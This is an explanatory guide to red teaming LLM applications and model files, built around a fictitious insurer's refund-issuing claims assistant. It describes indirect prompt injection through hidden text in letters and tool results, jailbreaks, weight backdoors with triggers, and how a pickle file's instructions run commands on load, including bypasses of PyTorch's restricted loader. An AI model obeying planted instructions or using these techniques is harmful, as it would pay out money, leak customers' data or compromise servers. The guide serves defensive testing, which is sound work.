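# Red teaming LLM applications and model files: how to test, benchmark and report

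## What is tested: the LLM application, its model files and the attacks on each

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, as an adversary would, to find how it fails. Organisations now red team their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including applications built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM application surrounds the model with instructions, data sources, tools and filters. The model files store what the model learned in training. Some model files can run an attacker's code as soon as a server loads them, and a tester who only chats with the application will miss this.

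Red teaming comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it from the Prussian army's tabletop game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through the RAND Corporation's Cold War exercises to the teams that assessed classified systems for the US National Security Agency in the 1980s. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) instead links the colour to the Soviet Union. Either way, the term was used in computer security well before AI developers adopted it.

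### An invented claims assistant

Suppose an insurer puts a claims assistant on its website. (The insurer, the assistant and all figures about them are fictitious.) The assistant uses an open-weight LLM, meaning that its developer lets anyone download the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The insurer downloaded the LLM from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where developers publish models. A second, much smaller model scores each claim for signs of fraud. A contractor trained it and saved it with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A retrieval system searches scanned letters from customers and passes the relevant ones to the LLM, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant also has a tool, a function that the LLM can ask the application to run. This one issues refunds of up to £500 without a clerk's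 approval.

A customer writes that the insurer charged her the excess twice after a burst pipe. The application sends her claim to the fraud classifier, which returns a low score, and the retrieval system finds two of her letters. The application joins the system prompt, her message, the letters and the score into one text. The system prompt holds the insurer's standing instructions: refund only what the records show as overpaid, never exceed £500, never discuss another customer's claim. The LLM continues the text with a request to use the refund tool, giving a claim number and the sum of £250. The application makes the payment, appends the payment system's reply to the text, and runs the LLM again to produce the answer the customer reads. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls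 software that works in such a loop an agent.

The server must first load both models, which carries its own risks. Serialization turns an object in memory into bytes for storage, and deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. The LLM comes as a model repository, the folder that its developer published on the hub. Its weights are in SafeTensors, a format that encodes only weight values (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PickleBall*, 2025). The repository also contains a configuration file, a template that arranges messages into the text the LLM receives and, in some cases, Python code. The fraud classifier is a single pickle file. A pickle file consists of instructions that can call functions during loading, so anyone who alters it can run commands on the server before any customer types a message.

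An attacker has five ways in:

| Entry point | Who could write there | What might happen at the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Any customer, or anyone with a customer's password | The customer talks the LLM into a refund that the rules forbid |
| A retrieved letter | Claimants, repair firms, anyone whose post the insurer scans | A line in very pale print tells the LLM to approve the next refund |
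| A tool's result | Whoever can fill in a field of the payment record | A payment reference contains instructions for the LLM |
| The model file | The contractor, or anyone able to replace the file in storage | The fraud classifier runs a command as it loads |
| The rest of the repository | The model's publisher, or a thief of the publisher's account | An altered template slips an extra instruction into every conversation |

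The LLM receives the message, the letter, the tool's result and the insurer's own instructions as one text. According to Vassilev and colleagues, many security faults in LLM applications arise because data and instructions have no separate channels, so an attacker can put instructions where the application expects data. They compare this to SQL injection, in which a database executes commands that somebody typed into a form. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's work, gives an example similar to the insurer's letter. A scammer sends an email with hidden text to a person whose assistant summarises the inbox, and the summary then includes a malicious link.

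Pickle files are still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. Publishers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file in the folder, so a server may load either one. The insurer has to check which file the server loads for both the LLM and the classifier.

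Few published tests cover both halves of such a system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) charts an earlier review of 69 papers on conventional cyber red teaming and 99 on AI red teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do in practice, but a gap this wide still matters. Some specialists defend the separation, arguing that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own procedures. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers exploit whichever weakness is easiest, whatever discipline it belongs to. The insurer's case supports their view, because someone who wants customers' records might find a badly guarded pickle file much easier to attack than a well-trained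 LLM.

### Terms for the attacks and their results

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in input or data, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. The injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions into the application, and indirect if they arrive in something the application fetches, such as a letter or a payment record. The user is often the victim of indirect injection. For example, a hidden line in a repair firm's invoice might cause the application to send a customer's refund to a different account while showing her a confirmation.

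Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection overlap, and the standard texts classify them differently. Vassilev and colleagues class a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) illustrates direct prompt injection with a user who overrides a ban on writing phishing emails, which most people would call a jailbreak. The insurer's customer who argues the LLM past its £500 limit has arguably done both. In a test record, where the text entered and what it caused matter more than the label.

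Whether an attack is worth testing depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attackers are, what they want, what they can reach and what resources they have. In one threat model for the insurer, the attacker is a repair firm that wants bigger payouts. It can send letters but cannot see the system prompt, and it is patient. The testers use the threat model to derive attack goals, which are specific bad outcomes such as "a refund above £500 leaves the account without a clerk's approval".

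A person, a rule or another model then judges whether an attempt succeeded. For the refund goal, a rule that checks the payment ledger is enough. Judging whether a reply revealed information about another customer's health takes a person or a second LLM, whose mistakes can make the result wrong.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as reached within a stated number of attempts per goal. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) instead define it as a share of probes (single inputs), which can give a very different figure for the same test session. They also caution that the rate describes only one session and may differ in a repeat, and that using it to compare unrelated applications can mislead.

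### How red teaming differs from a scan, a penetration test and a benchmark

A vulnerability scan checks a system for flaws that somebody has already listed. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a NIST manual that the Japanese guide still recommends, describes how a scanner identifies the software on a machine and looks it up in a database of known vulnerabilities. Scans are quick, but they raise many false alarms and cannot detect when several minor flaws add up to a serious one. At the insurer, a scan might check the fraud classifier's file for functions on a list of dangerous ones.

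In a penetration test, the testers then try to exploit the flaw, to confirm that it exists and to find out how far an attacker could get with it. According to Scarfone and colleagues, most penetration tests involve looking for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. The insurer's testers might show that an outsider can overwrite the classifier in storage, then replace it with a harmless marked file and see which parts of the network the server can reach when it loads that file.

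A benchmark compares a model's score on a fixed set of cases with the scores of other models or of last month's version. The fixed set makes the scores comparable, but it also limits what they cover. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined, whereas their red team also explores unfamiliar harms and helps to define them. A public benchmark is unlikely to contain the insurer's refund rule or its customers' letters. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that when another company operates the LLM, the application around it may be insecure even if that company has tested its model well.

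Red teamers try to find out what a particular adversary could bring about by any route, and they can use all the other methods to do so. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft operation in which the team used prompt injections in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, used another injection to make the system write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract users' private data. Neither a scan for known flaws nor a benchmark of the model alone would have had much chance of finding that sequence.

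Organisations differ on where penetration testing ends and AI red teaming begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that the term AI red teaming is used for anything from security assessments that include penetration testing to evaluations of generative features alone. Their own team tests for harmful content as well as security breaches, and it also simulates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Majumdar and colleagues would extend the term much further, to include a critique that begins before the system is built and asks whether the problem needs AI at all. A team with three weeks and a test account would struggle to do all of this, but even in a narrow test of the claims assistant, it should ask whether the LLM should be able to issue refunds without a clerk. If the insurer withdraws that power, the attacks that depend on it will no longer work.

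### Repeatable and probabilistic failures

A malicious model file usually does the same thing at every load, because its instructions are fixed and the loader follows them in order. One load on an isolated machine, with a record of the command that ran, is therefore enough to prove the fault. Anyone with the same file and library versions can repeat the test, so the tester should keep both, along with the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes. However, Kellas and colleagues report that some malicious pickle files found on Hugging Face collect details of the machine they run on, and code that can recognise a machine can also be written to do nothing on a tester's machine.

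The same attack may fail against an LLM nine times and succeed on the tenth. The LLM computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and, at common settings, draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a refund the next. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds that the LLM's surroundings also change, as they do at the insurer, where new letters arrive every day. It warns that an attack that fails in a test may later succeed in operation, and that one that succeeded may fail under other circumstances.

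Suppose that a hidden instruction in a letter works with probability *p* at each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10%, ten attempts will miss the fault 35% of the time, and the tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If *p* is one in a thousand, most small tests will miss the fault, but an attacker who can try a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting a refund. Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who rewrites the letter after each refusal will probably do better than these figures, and one whose account the insurer locks after five tries will do worse.

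A single screenshot of a jailbreak proves that the failure can happen but is almost no evidence of how often it does. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to set clear criteria for success and a matching number of repetitions, and to log the conditions and results. It also warns that real attackers may still succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails, since the testers had limited time and resources. If the insurer rewrites the system prompt to stop an injection, the testers have to run the whole series of attempts again and compare the counts. Replacing a bad pickle file is simpler to verify, because the insurer can check the new file, record its hash and consider the finding closed for as long as the hash stays the same.

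Backdoors in the weights don't fit either pattern neatly. Vassilev and colleagues describe models that an attacker has trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the input, and cite research in which these backdoors survived fine-tuning (further training for a specific use) and additional safety training. A SafeTensors file can contain such a backdoor because it is stored in the weights and doesn't need code to run when the file loads. A tester who knows the trigger may be able to reproduce the failure almost at will, but one who doesn't could send the claims assistant thousands of messages without setting it off.

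## Deciding what to test, as which attacker and under what rules

Testers with three weeks cannot try every attack on the claims assistant, so they have to choose which ones to try. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming programmes, says red teaming usually aims for coverage, meaning a view of everything harmful a system might do. It adds that the field lacks a coherent theory, and without one it is hard to say when a test has covered enough. A written plan at least records what the testers chose, what they left out and why.

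### From the inventory to the logs

Planning starts with an inventory of models, files, data and tools. The Japan AI Safety Institute has the lead tester collect system and network diagrams and trace where the LLM's input comes from and where its output goes. For each model, plug-in and library, the tester notes the version, the permissions and whether the organisation built it, bought it or adapted it from open-source code. At the invented insurer, this takes two days. The tester discovers that the filter for suspicious instructions checks customers' messages but not their letters, and that the server still holds a second fraud classifier, which a data scientist downloaded from the hub in spring and forgot.

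Next, the insurer's staff list what they absolutely cannot allow the system to do. Majumdar and colleagues recommend this step because it often exposes unspoken assumptions. The insurer's list has four entries: money goes to someone who isn't owed it, a customer sees another customer's claim, an outsider runs commands on the server, and the assistant wrongly tells a family after a fire that their policy doesn't cover them. The last can happen without an attacker, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when an adversary extracts it.

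Each harm that involves an attacker needs at least one threat model. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes advice on software security, borrows four questions for this step: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? The insurer has to assign the third question to someone before testing begins.

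The plan then specifies which accounts, keys and logs the testers can use and which copy of the system they may attack. It should set a number of attempts per attack goal as well as a number of days, since an LLM that refuses once may comply later. It also states when the testers may give up on a goal and what would halt the whole exercise. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants all parties to agree on these stop/go criteria in advance, and on how to handle a real attack that occurs during the test.

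Rules of engagement set out in writing what the owner permits. The invented insurer's might read:

- Attack only the staging copy (a replica for testing), which holds invented customers and a payment system that moves no money.
- Use harmless marked files in place of malicious ones, and never upload them to a public hub.
- On reaching any real customer's data, stop, note the location and phone the duty security officer.
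- Report a fault that a stranger could exploit today without waiting for the final report.
- At the end, close the test accounts and restore every filter and alarm that the team relaxed.

If the insurer rented its LLM from another company, the testers would also have to follow that company's terms, which might, for example, limit the number of queries.

Choosing the team comes sixth here, although the Japanese guide has managers form it at the outset. The Institute says the lead tester must be independent of the manager in charge of the system, who supplies information and is later responsible for the repairs. The insurer picks a security engineer, a machine-learning engineer from another department, an outside specialist and a claims handler, who can recognise an implausible refund. Bullwinkel and colleagues also rely on subject experts where an LLM is a poor judge, as in medicine. They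 want testers who read disturbing output to be able to step away from it.

Testers also have to decide how to log their work before the first attempt, because nobody can reconstruct a missing record. For manual attacks, the Institute recommends a proxy, a program that relays all traffic and keeps a copy. OWASP adds that an organisation should log prompts before retrieval, during retrieval and after any rewriting. Without the record from retrieval, the insurer couldn't tell whether the LLM ignored an instruction in a letter or never received the letter.

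### Three published procedures

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe each red-team operation by the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques used, the weakness exploited and the impact. They plan from the impact first because they find this makes results more relevant to real risks. They then consider what the system can do and where people use it. For example, a small model that cannot read base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, does not need testing with base64-encoded instructions. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Simple handwritten attacks often worked as well as methods that use a model's internal calculations to optimise the input.

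The invented insurer could use Microsoft's approach. It would start with the outcome "£500 goes to the wrong person", list every route to it and try the easiest first. One route might not involve AI. In one of Microsoft's case studies, a video-processing application relied on an outdated component, and a malicious video file could give an attacker access to internal resources.

The Japan AI Safety Institute sets out fifteen red-teaming steps, with five for preparing, five for attacking and five for reporting and repairing. Testers, data scientists and risk managers meet to write risk scenarios, describing in each a point of concern and the damage that might follow. They must consider seven perspectives, including security, fairness and misinformation. The insurer would therefore have to ask whether the assistant treats a claim in broken English worse than the same claim in fluent English.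 Security engineers might never think of that question. If managers rule out a high-risk scenario on ethical or legal grounds, the testers must still mention it in the report.

OWASP divides the work into four phases. At the insurer, the model phase would cover where each model came from, whether its file contains malware and how the LLM behaves on its own. The implementation phase would test the system prompt, the filters and the store of letters. In the system phase, the testers would attack the server, the refund tool's permissions and the software suppliers. The runtime phase concerns people, such as a clerk who no longer reads the refunds the assistant proposes. The checklists for the four phases contain more than 200 tasks, including a check for information leaking through the hardware's power consumption. A small insurer can skip that check, and OWASP advises newcomers to start small.

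For model files, OWASP's procedure is the most useful of the three because it has organisations scan a model for malware when they acquire it. None of Microsoft's five case studies or the Japanese guide's three worked attack scenarios starts from a model file. All three procedures are based on expert experience, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement. The insurer could sensibly take its goals from Microsoft's method and its approvals and repairs from the Japanese one, then read OWASP's checklists for anything it has missed.

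### Who tests, how much they know and what they attack

Inside testers know the business and can start quickly, but they may be reluctant to embarrass a colleague, and few companies employ people who know both LLMs and conventional security. An outside firm can supply the skills and some independence, though it isn't wholly independent if it hopes for next year's contract. It also has to see confidential data. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests a contract that covers confidentiality, bans subcontracting, allows audits where necessary and specifies who is liable if the test causes damage. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports wide support for large-scale third-party testing but few attempts to organise it. The insurer's mixed team is a reasonable compromise, provided that the outside specialist may report directly to the board.

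In a black-box test, the testers know no more than an outsider. In a white-box test they see the internal design, and in a grey-box test they see part of it. A black-box test can make the system look safer than it is, because a tester with three weeks may spend two of them learning what a patient attacker could take a year to learn. OWASP suggests grey-box testing for applications that are deeply embedded in a business, or an "assumed breach" test, which starts from access that an intruder might already have gained. Testers with inside knowledge may find attacks that no outsider would, so the record should state what they knew. White-box testing of the insurer's LLM is realistic because its weights are public and any attacker can download them to practise on, but the system prompt isn't public.

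Attacking the bare model takes little time or money, and it can begin before the application exists. OWASP notes that attack patterns that work there also give testers a starting point for the whole system. But results can change in either direction once the model is part of the application. A filter may stop a jailbreak that worked on the bare model, while a sentence that was harmless there may trigger the refund tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on models alone may not carry over to production systems. Testing the live service would give the most realistic results, but it could slow the service for customers and trigger alarms. A staging copy avoids these problems but may behave differently. The insurer's testers therefore screen attacks on the bare model, confirm them on the staging copy and check that its settings match those of the live service.

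The last choice is between a broad search and a deep search of a few goals. Suppose the budget allows 600 attempts, and each attempt at a goal with a fault has an independent 5% chance of revealing it. Three attempts at each of 200 goals would reveal a given fault 14% of the time, while a hundred attempts at each of six goals would reveal it more than 99% of the time. If all 200 goals had such a fault, the broad search would find about 28 of them and the deep search at most six. So a broad search is better for discovering problems in a system that nobody has tested, but its failure to find a fault for a particular goal is weak evidence of safety. Automated tools make a broad search easy, so the insurer gives them two days and spends the rest of its time on the harms it has named.

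### Is red teaming done for show?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed recent exercises and the research literature and found no settled definition of AI red teaming. They argue that presenting it as a remedy for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and they offer a set of questions for planning future exercises.

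Majumdar and colleagues argue that testers concentrate on flaws in the model, neglect the people and software around it, and usually arrive after the important decisions. They also say red teaming becomes "performative" if nobody tracks and ranks the findings, fixes the faults and checks the fixes. They propose critical review at seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the invented insurer, such a review might have caught the forgotten classifier, which no conversation with the assistant would reveal.

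The second complaint is stronger. A narrow test can be honest and useful if the people who commission it describe it as narrow, whereas a company that spends one afternoon on each of seven stages may learn little, even if its report is long. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their approach is hard to coordinate and that methods from conventional security may not transfer fully to AI. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) calls for tests that are well designed, effective and replicable, and for social scientists to study the work with computer scientists, neither of which a wider scope alone would achieve.

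A better scope document names the person who must repair each kind of fault, lists what nobody will test and specifies which result would change a decision. For example, the insurer's director of claims might sign a statement that the refund tool stays off if a planted letter triggers a refund more than once in 100 attempts. The critics are right about any exercise in which no result could delay the launch.

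### Two threat models for the invented insurer

| | A claimant who plants instructions in a letter | A stranger who publishes a model file |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A policyholder with a genuine small claim | Someone who has never heard of the insurer |
| Aim | Refunds he isn't owed, or details of a neighbour's claim | Passwords and cloud keys from any machine that loads the file |
| Reach | The chat window and the post; he sees the assistant's replies | A free account on the model hub; nothing at the insurer until an employee loads the file |
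| Knowledge | Not the system prompt or filters, but he can download the same LLM | How common libraries load models, but not the insurer's network |
| Resources | A month of evenings and about 30 letters; the insurer knows his address | A week's work, which he can repeat under another name |
| Route | The scanner reads the instruction, retrieval selects the letter, the LLM obeys and the tool pays | A data scientist finds the file, downloads it and loads it on a machine with access to claims data |
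| Weakness | The LLM receives letters and rules as one text, and the tool accepts its request | Loading can run code, and the machine holds real credentials |
| Damage | Up to £500 a time; a breach of privacy | Stolen letters, altered fraud scores, a route into other systems |
| Attack goals | An unowed refund appears in the test ledger; a reply contains a marked fact from another invented customer's file | A harmless marked file runs a command as it loads; the same process can open the letter store; it can contact an outside address |
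| Judge | A rule that checks the ledger; a search for the marked fact | The isolated machine's logs |
| Testers' access | The staging copy; one tester sees the system prompt and another doesn't | A private model repository and a copy of the data scientist's machine, with dummy credentials |
| Stopping rule | 149 attempts per goal | One clear result per goal, or at once if a real credential appears |
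| Out of scope | Stealing another customer's identity | Publishing on the hub; attacking the hub itself |

The figure of 149 comes from the claimant's finances. If each letter costs him £10 in time and postage and a success brings £500, the attack is profitable when more than 2% of his letters work. If 149 independent attempts all fail, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. They need more letters than he would send because they are estimating a rate and because other claimants could copy a method that works. The risk of prosecution raises his costs, so the real threshold is probably higher. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of security as making an attack cost more than it gains.

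Those 149 failures could be misleading if they all had the same trivial cause. The Japanese guide separates attack scenarios into three steps, which are getting an instruction to the LLM, getting a harmful output from it and getting that output past later checks. If the scanner cannot read pale print, the attack fails at the first step and the testers have learned nothing about the LLM. They should then put a legible instruction directly into the letter store and continue from there.

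It is uncertain whether anyone at the insurer would load the stranger's file. The testers don't need to trick a colleague to find out. The forgotten classifier shows that staff already download models, and the testers can check the download records to see how often. They can then assume that somebody has loaded a bad file and measure what it can reach. If the process that loads it can open the letter store, the insurer can remove that permission now, without knowing which file an attacker might publish later.

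## How loading a pickled model runs code

A pickle file is a small program, and loading the file runs it. Python's pickle module simulates a simple machine that reads the file one instruction at a time. The machine keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of items that it adds to and takes from at the top. At the last instruction, it returns the top item to the program that loaded the file. In a benign model file, this item is the model.

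*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 instructions. Most do routine work, such as placing a number on the stack or starting an empty list. But pickle can store almost any Python object, including objects of a type the programmer defined, and rebuilding those may require the programmer's own code. The machine can therefore fetch a function from any Python module on the computer and call it.

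### A file that prints a word

Suppose that a file contains the five instructions below. When Python loads it, the word "hello" appears on the screen.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top item last) |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the names `builtins` and `print` | Fetches the function `print` from Python's standard functions | `print` |
| BINUNICODE, with the text "hello" | Reads the text | `print`, "hello" |
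| TUPLE1 | Wraps the top item in a list of arguments with one entry | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Takes the arguments, calls the function with them and puts the result in its place | None |
| STOP | Returns the top item and ends | Empty |

`print` displays text and returns None, Python's value for "nothing", so the program that loaded the file receives None instead of a model. Checking the returned object would be too late, because the function has already run. The machine never checks whether `print` has anything to do with rebuilding a model.

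Legitimate software produces files with the same structure. As Kellas and colleagues explain, a Python class can have a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Python writes both into the file when it saves an object of that class, and calls the function when it loads the file. A class might use `__reduce__` to return a function that reads weights from disk, but an attacker can make it return a different function with a few lines of code.

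An attacker could adapt the example by replacing `print` with a function that passes commands to the operating system, and "hello" with a command, while keeping the instructions in the same order. REDUCE would then run the command with all the permissions of the program that loaded the file. The harmless marked file used by the invented insurer's testers works the same way, but its command only writes a dated line to a log.

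Attackers have published files like this. *From .pth to p0wned*, a report by the security company Rapid7, describes models on Hugging Face whose commands downloaded and started a program that gives an outsider remote control of the machine. Two of the files were only 495 bytes long, too small for a useful model. A victim might have noticed a problem, but only after the command had run. To stay hidden, an attacker can have the file build a working model as well as run the command.

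### Importing, invoking and altering

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sensitive instructions by whether they import, invoke or alter something. A harmless model file needs all three kinds. For example, the file for a model saved with PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, imports a dictionary class and a function that rebuilds tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold the weights. It invokes the class to create an empty dictionary, and the function to turn stored bytes into a tensor of the right shape. It then alters the dictionary by adding the tensor under a name, and moves on to the next tensor.

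Each operation can also do harm. Importing a module runs its top-level code, although the module must already be on the victim's computer. Invoking a function can run a command, as described above. Altering objects is easier to overlook, but it can affect objects outside the model. Qin and colleagues demonstrate an attack in which a file changes one of Python's internal lookup tables so that a later instruction fetches a dangerous function the file never names openly.

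Published lists of the dangerous instructions differ. Ohayon and colleagues name six that can run code. Qin and colleagues include several more, such as BUILD, which can call one of an object's methods while restoring its saved state. A tester should use the longer list, but it won't separate benign files from malicious ones, since benign files contain the same instructions.

Looking at which functions a file uses helps more, though not always. The function `getattr`, which looks up a named part of an object, might be useful to an attacker, but Ohayon and colleagues point out that it also appears in the training settings files that Hugging Face's Transformers library saves automatically.

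### PyTorch's archive

A PyTorch file usually ends in .pt or .pth. According to *Serialization semantics*, PyTorch's guide to saving and loading, `torch.save` has produced an uncompressed ZIP archive by default since version 1.6.0. The archive contains a pickle file named `data.pkl`, a folder named `data` that holds the weights, and small files that record the format version and, since PyTorch 2.1.0, the byte order. The pickle file contains the instructions for assembling the model and refers to the weights in the `data` folder.

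Most of a large archive is therefore plain numbers, and the part that can run code may be very small. An attacker can alter `data.pkl` and leave the weights unchanged, so the model still gets its usual scores on any accuracy test.

PyTorch recommends saving only a model's state dict, a dictionary of named tensors. The recipient creates the model from code they already have and loads those tensors into it. Saving the whole model object instead is convenient, but loading the pickle then also requires importing the classes that the object uses.

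### The restricted loader

A restricted loader permits only the functions and classes on a list. Ohayon and colleagues reproduce Python's recipe for writing one, which lists five harmless names. PyTorch has a list suited to models, which applies when a program calls `torch.load` with `weights_only=True`.

In an older copy of PyTorch's source code, the list includes tensor classes, number types, two kinds of dictionary and about ten functions that rebuild tensors. When the loader reaches a GLOBAL instruction, it looks for the name on this list and, if the name isn't there, stops with an error without importing anything. The "hello" file would therefore fail at its first instruction. When the loader reaches a REDUCE instruction, it checks the function against the list again. Users can add functions to the list, except those from four modules that give access to the operating system or Python's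 internals.

The restricted loader first appeared in PyTorch 1.13 in November 2022, as an option users had to turn on. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* called the old default "inherently unsafe" and cited an attack by a ByteDance intern on large computing clusters. The maintainers began warning users in version 2.4 and made the restricted loader the default in version 2.6, which the newsletter Weekly Project News dates to 29 January 2025.

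The default protects only programs that call `torch.load` without supplying their own pickle module. If the hypothetical insurer's server opens the fraud classifier with Python's `pickle.load`, upgrading PyTorch won't protect it.

### Two flaws in the restricted loader

Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, showed that `weights_only=True` was unsafe, though PyTorch's documentation had presented it as safe for years. Even with the option on, `torch.load` accepted files in TorchScript, another PyTorch format, and weaknesses in TorchScript allowed a file to run commands.

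OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed. The entry appeared in April 2025, almost three months after 2.6.0 was released, so users who kept PyTorch up to date already had the fix, while those who relied on the option in an older version were less safe than they thought.

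Another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026. CVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a file that corrupts memory during a restricted load and might then run an attacker's code. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 and lists no known exploitation as of 30 January. Part of the cause, according to OSV, was poor checking of the instructions that add entries to a dictionary. In the older source code, the loader checks that an object is a list before adding an item to it, but makes no such check for dictionaries.

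PyTorch 2.10.0 contains the fix, but a June 2026 copy of Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. A tester should therefore record the installed PyTorch version as well as the `weights_only` setting.

In both cases the attacker bypassed the list of permitted functions without needing a dangerous function on it. This suggests that such a list is a sound defence only if the rest of the loader is sound too. PyTorch added a warning to its documentation in October 2025 that a restricted load may still corrupt memory and doesn't prevent denial of service, in which a file makes the program crash or hang.

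### Why users switch it off

The restricted loader also rejects harmless models. Kellas and colleagues were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that had models only in pickle format. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model used a function or class outside PyTorch's list. Users had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Only 36 functions and classes caused all the rejections, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy.

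When a model fails to load, the error message suggests turning the restriction off only if the user trusts the file's source, or adding the missing function to the list only if the user trusts that function. Turning the restriction off is quicker, and PyTorch's guide recommends it for old files that contain a whole model object.

A library's developers sometimes turn off the restriction for all its users. Flair, a text-processing library, does this in its loading function because its models need functions outside the list. Kellas and colleagues cite a Flair model with more than a million downloads. Its users might have the latest PyTorch and wrongly assume that the default protects them.

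Other developers have added to the list instead. transformers' *Add safe_globals to resume training on PyTorch 2.6* permits certain NumPy objects, but only while the library reloads its own saved training state. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes a separate restricted loader, with a narrow list, for some files from the company's software for training large models. Both approaches take more work than switching the protection off, but they still prevent a file from calling arbitrary functions.

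The invented insurer can force the restriction on by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 on its servers. This overrides every call to `torch.load`, including calls inside libraries. Some models may then stop loading until an engineer has reviewed the functions they need. A similar variable turns the restriction off for calls that don't specify it, so the testers should check that nobody has set that variable.

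### PickleBall's list for each library

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate list for each library. They reasoned that a benign flair model should need only the functions and classes that flair uses to rebuild its models, and that these can be found in flair's source code.

PickleBall starts from the definition of the model's class. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and then examines the classes of that function's arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the classes of its attributes. It continues until it has examined every class it has found. The analysis takes a median of 14 seconds per library and produces a long list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call.

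PickleBall's loader then enforces both lists. If a file imports something outside the list, the loader substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Harmless models often contain leftover training records that aren't needed for predictions, and the placeholders let these models work anyway.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. It stopped every malicious file and loaded 201 of the harmless models. PyTorch's restricted loader also stopped every malicious file but loaded only 157 harmless models, rejecting all 95 from four of the libraries. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 but failed on two models from another library, both of which PyTorch's loader had accepted.

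PickleBall failed on 51 harmless models altogether:

| Library | Models that failed | Cause, according to Kellas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 36 of 51 | The file and the library use different names for the same class |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 8 of 12 | The same mismatch of names |
| PyAnnote (speech) | 4 of 14 | Three used information added after the model's creation; one relied on an outdated class |
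| MeloTTS (speech) | 2 of 8 | The model loads a second pickle file while running |
| flair (text) | 1 of 18 | It used information added after the model's creation |

Qin and colleagues say instead that the YOLOv11 failures occur because the models rely on customised or potentially harmful functions, including `getattr`, to rebuild some of their parts. A mismatch of names should be fairly easy to fix, but if the models need `getattr`, the fix would mean permitting a function that attackers can also use.

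PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious files, which is encouraging, but 82 of them came from collections of files that scanners had already caught on Hugging Face. None of their makers had any reason to try to defeat PickleBall. PickleBall's lists also permit far more than the models use. The 18 flair models imported 34 different items and called six, while the lists for flair allowed 1,186 imports and 62 calls. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do damage, although they know of no such attack.

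Ohayon and colleagues object that a separate list for each library is too much work to scale up. Kellas and colleagues did have to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would run. Ohayon and colleagues also claim that the method depends on verified harmless models, but this seems mistaken, because PickleBall derives its lists from source code and its developers used the harmless models to test them. A more basic worry is that every restricted loader has to load a file that may be malicious, while a scanner can inspect the file without loading it.

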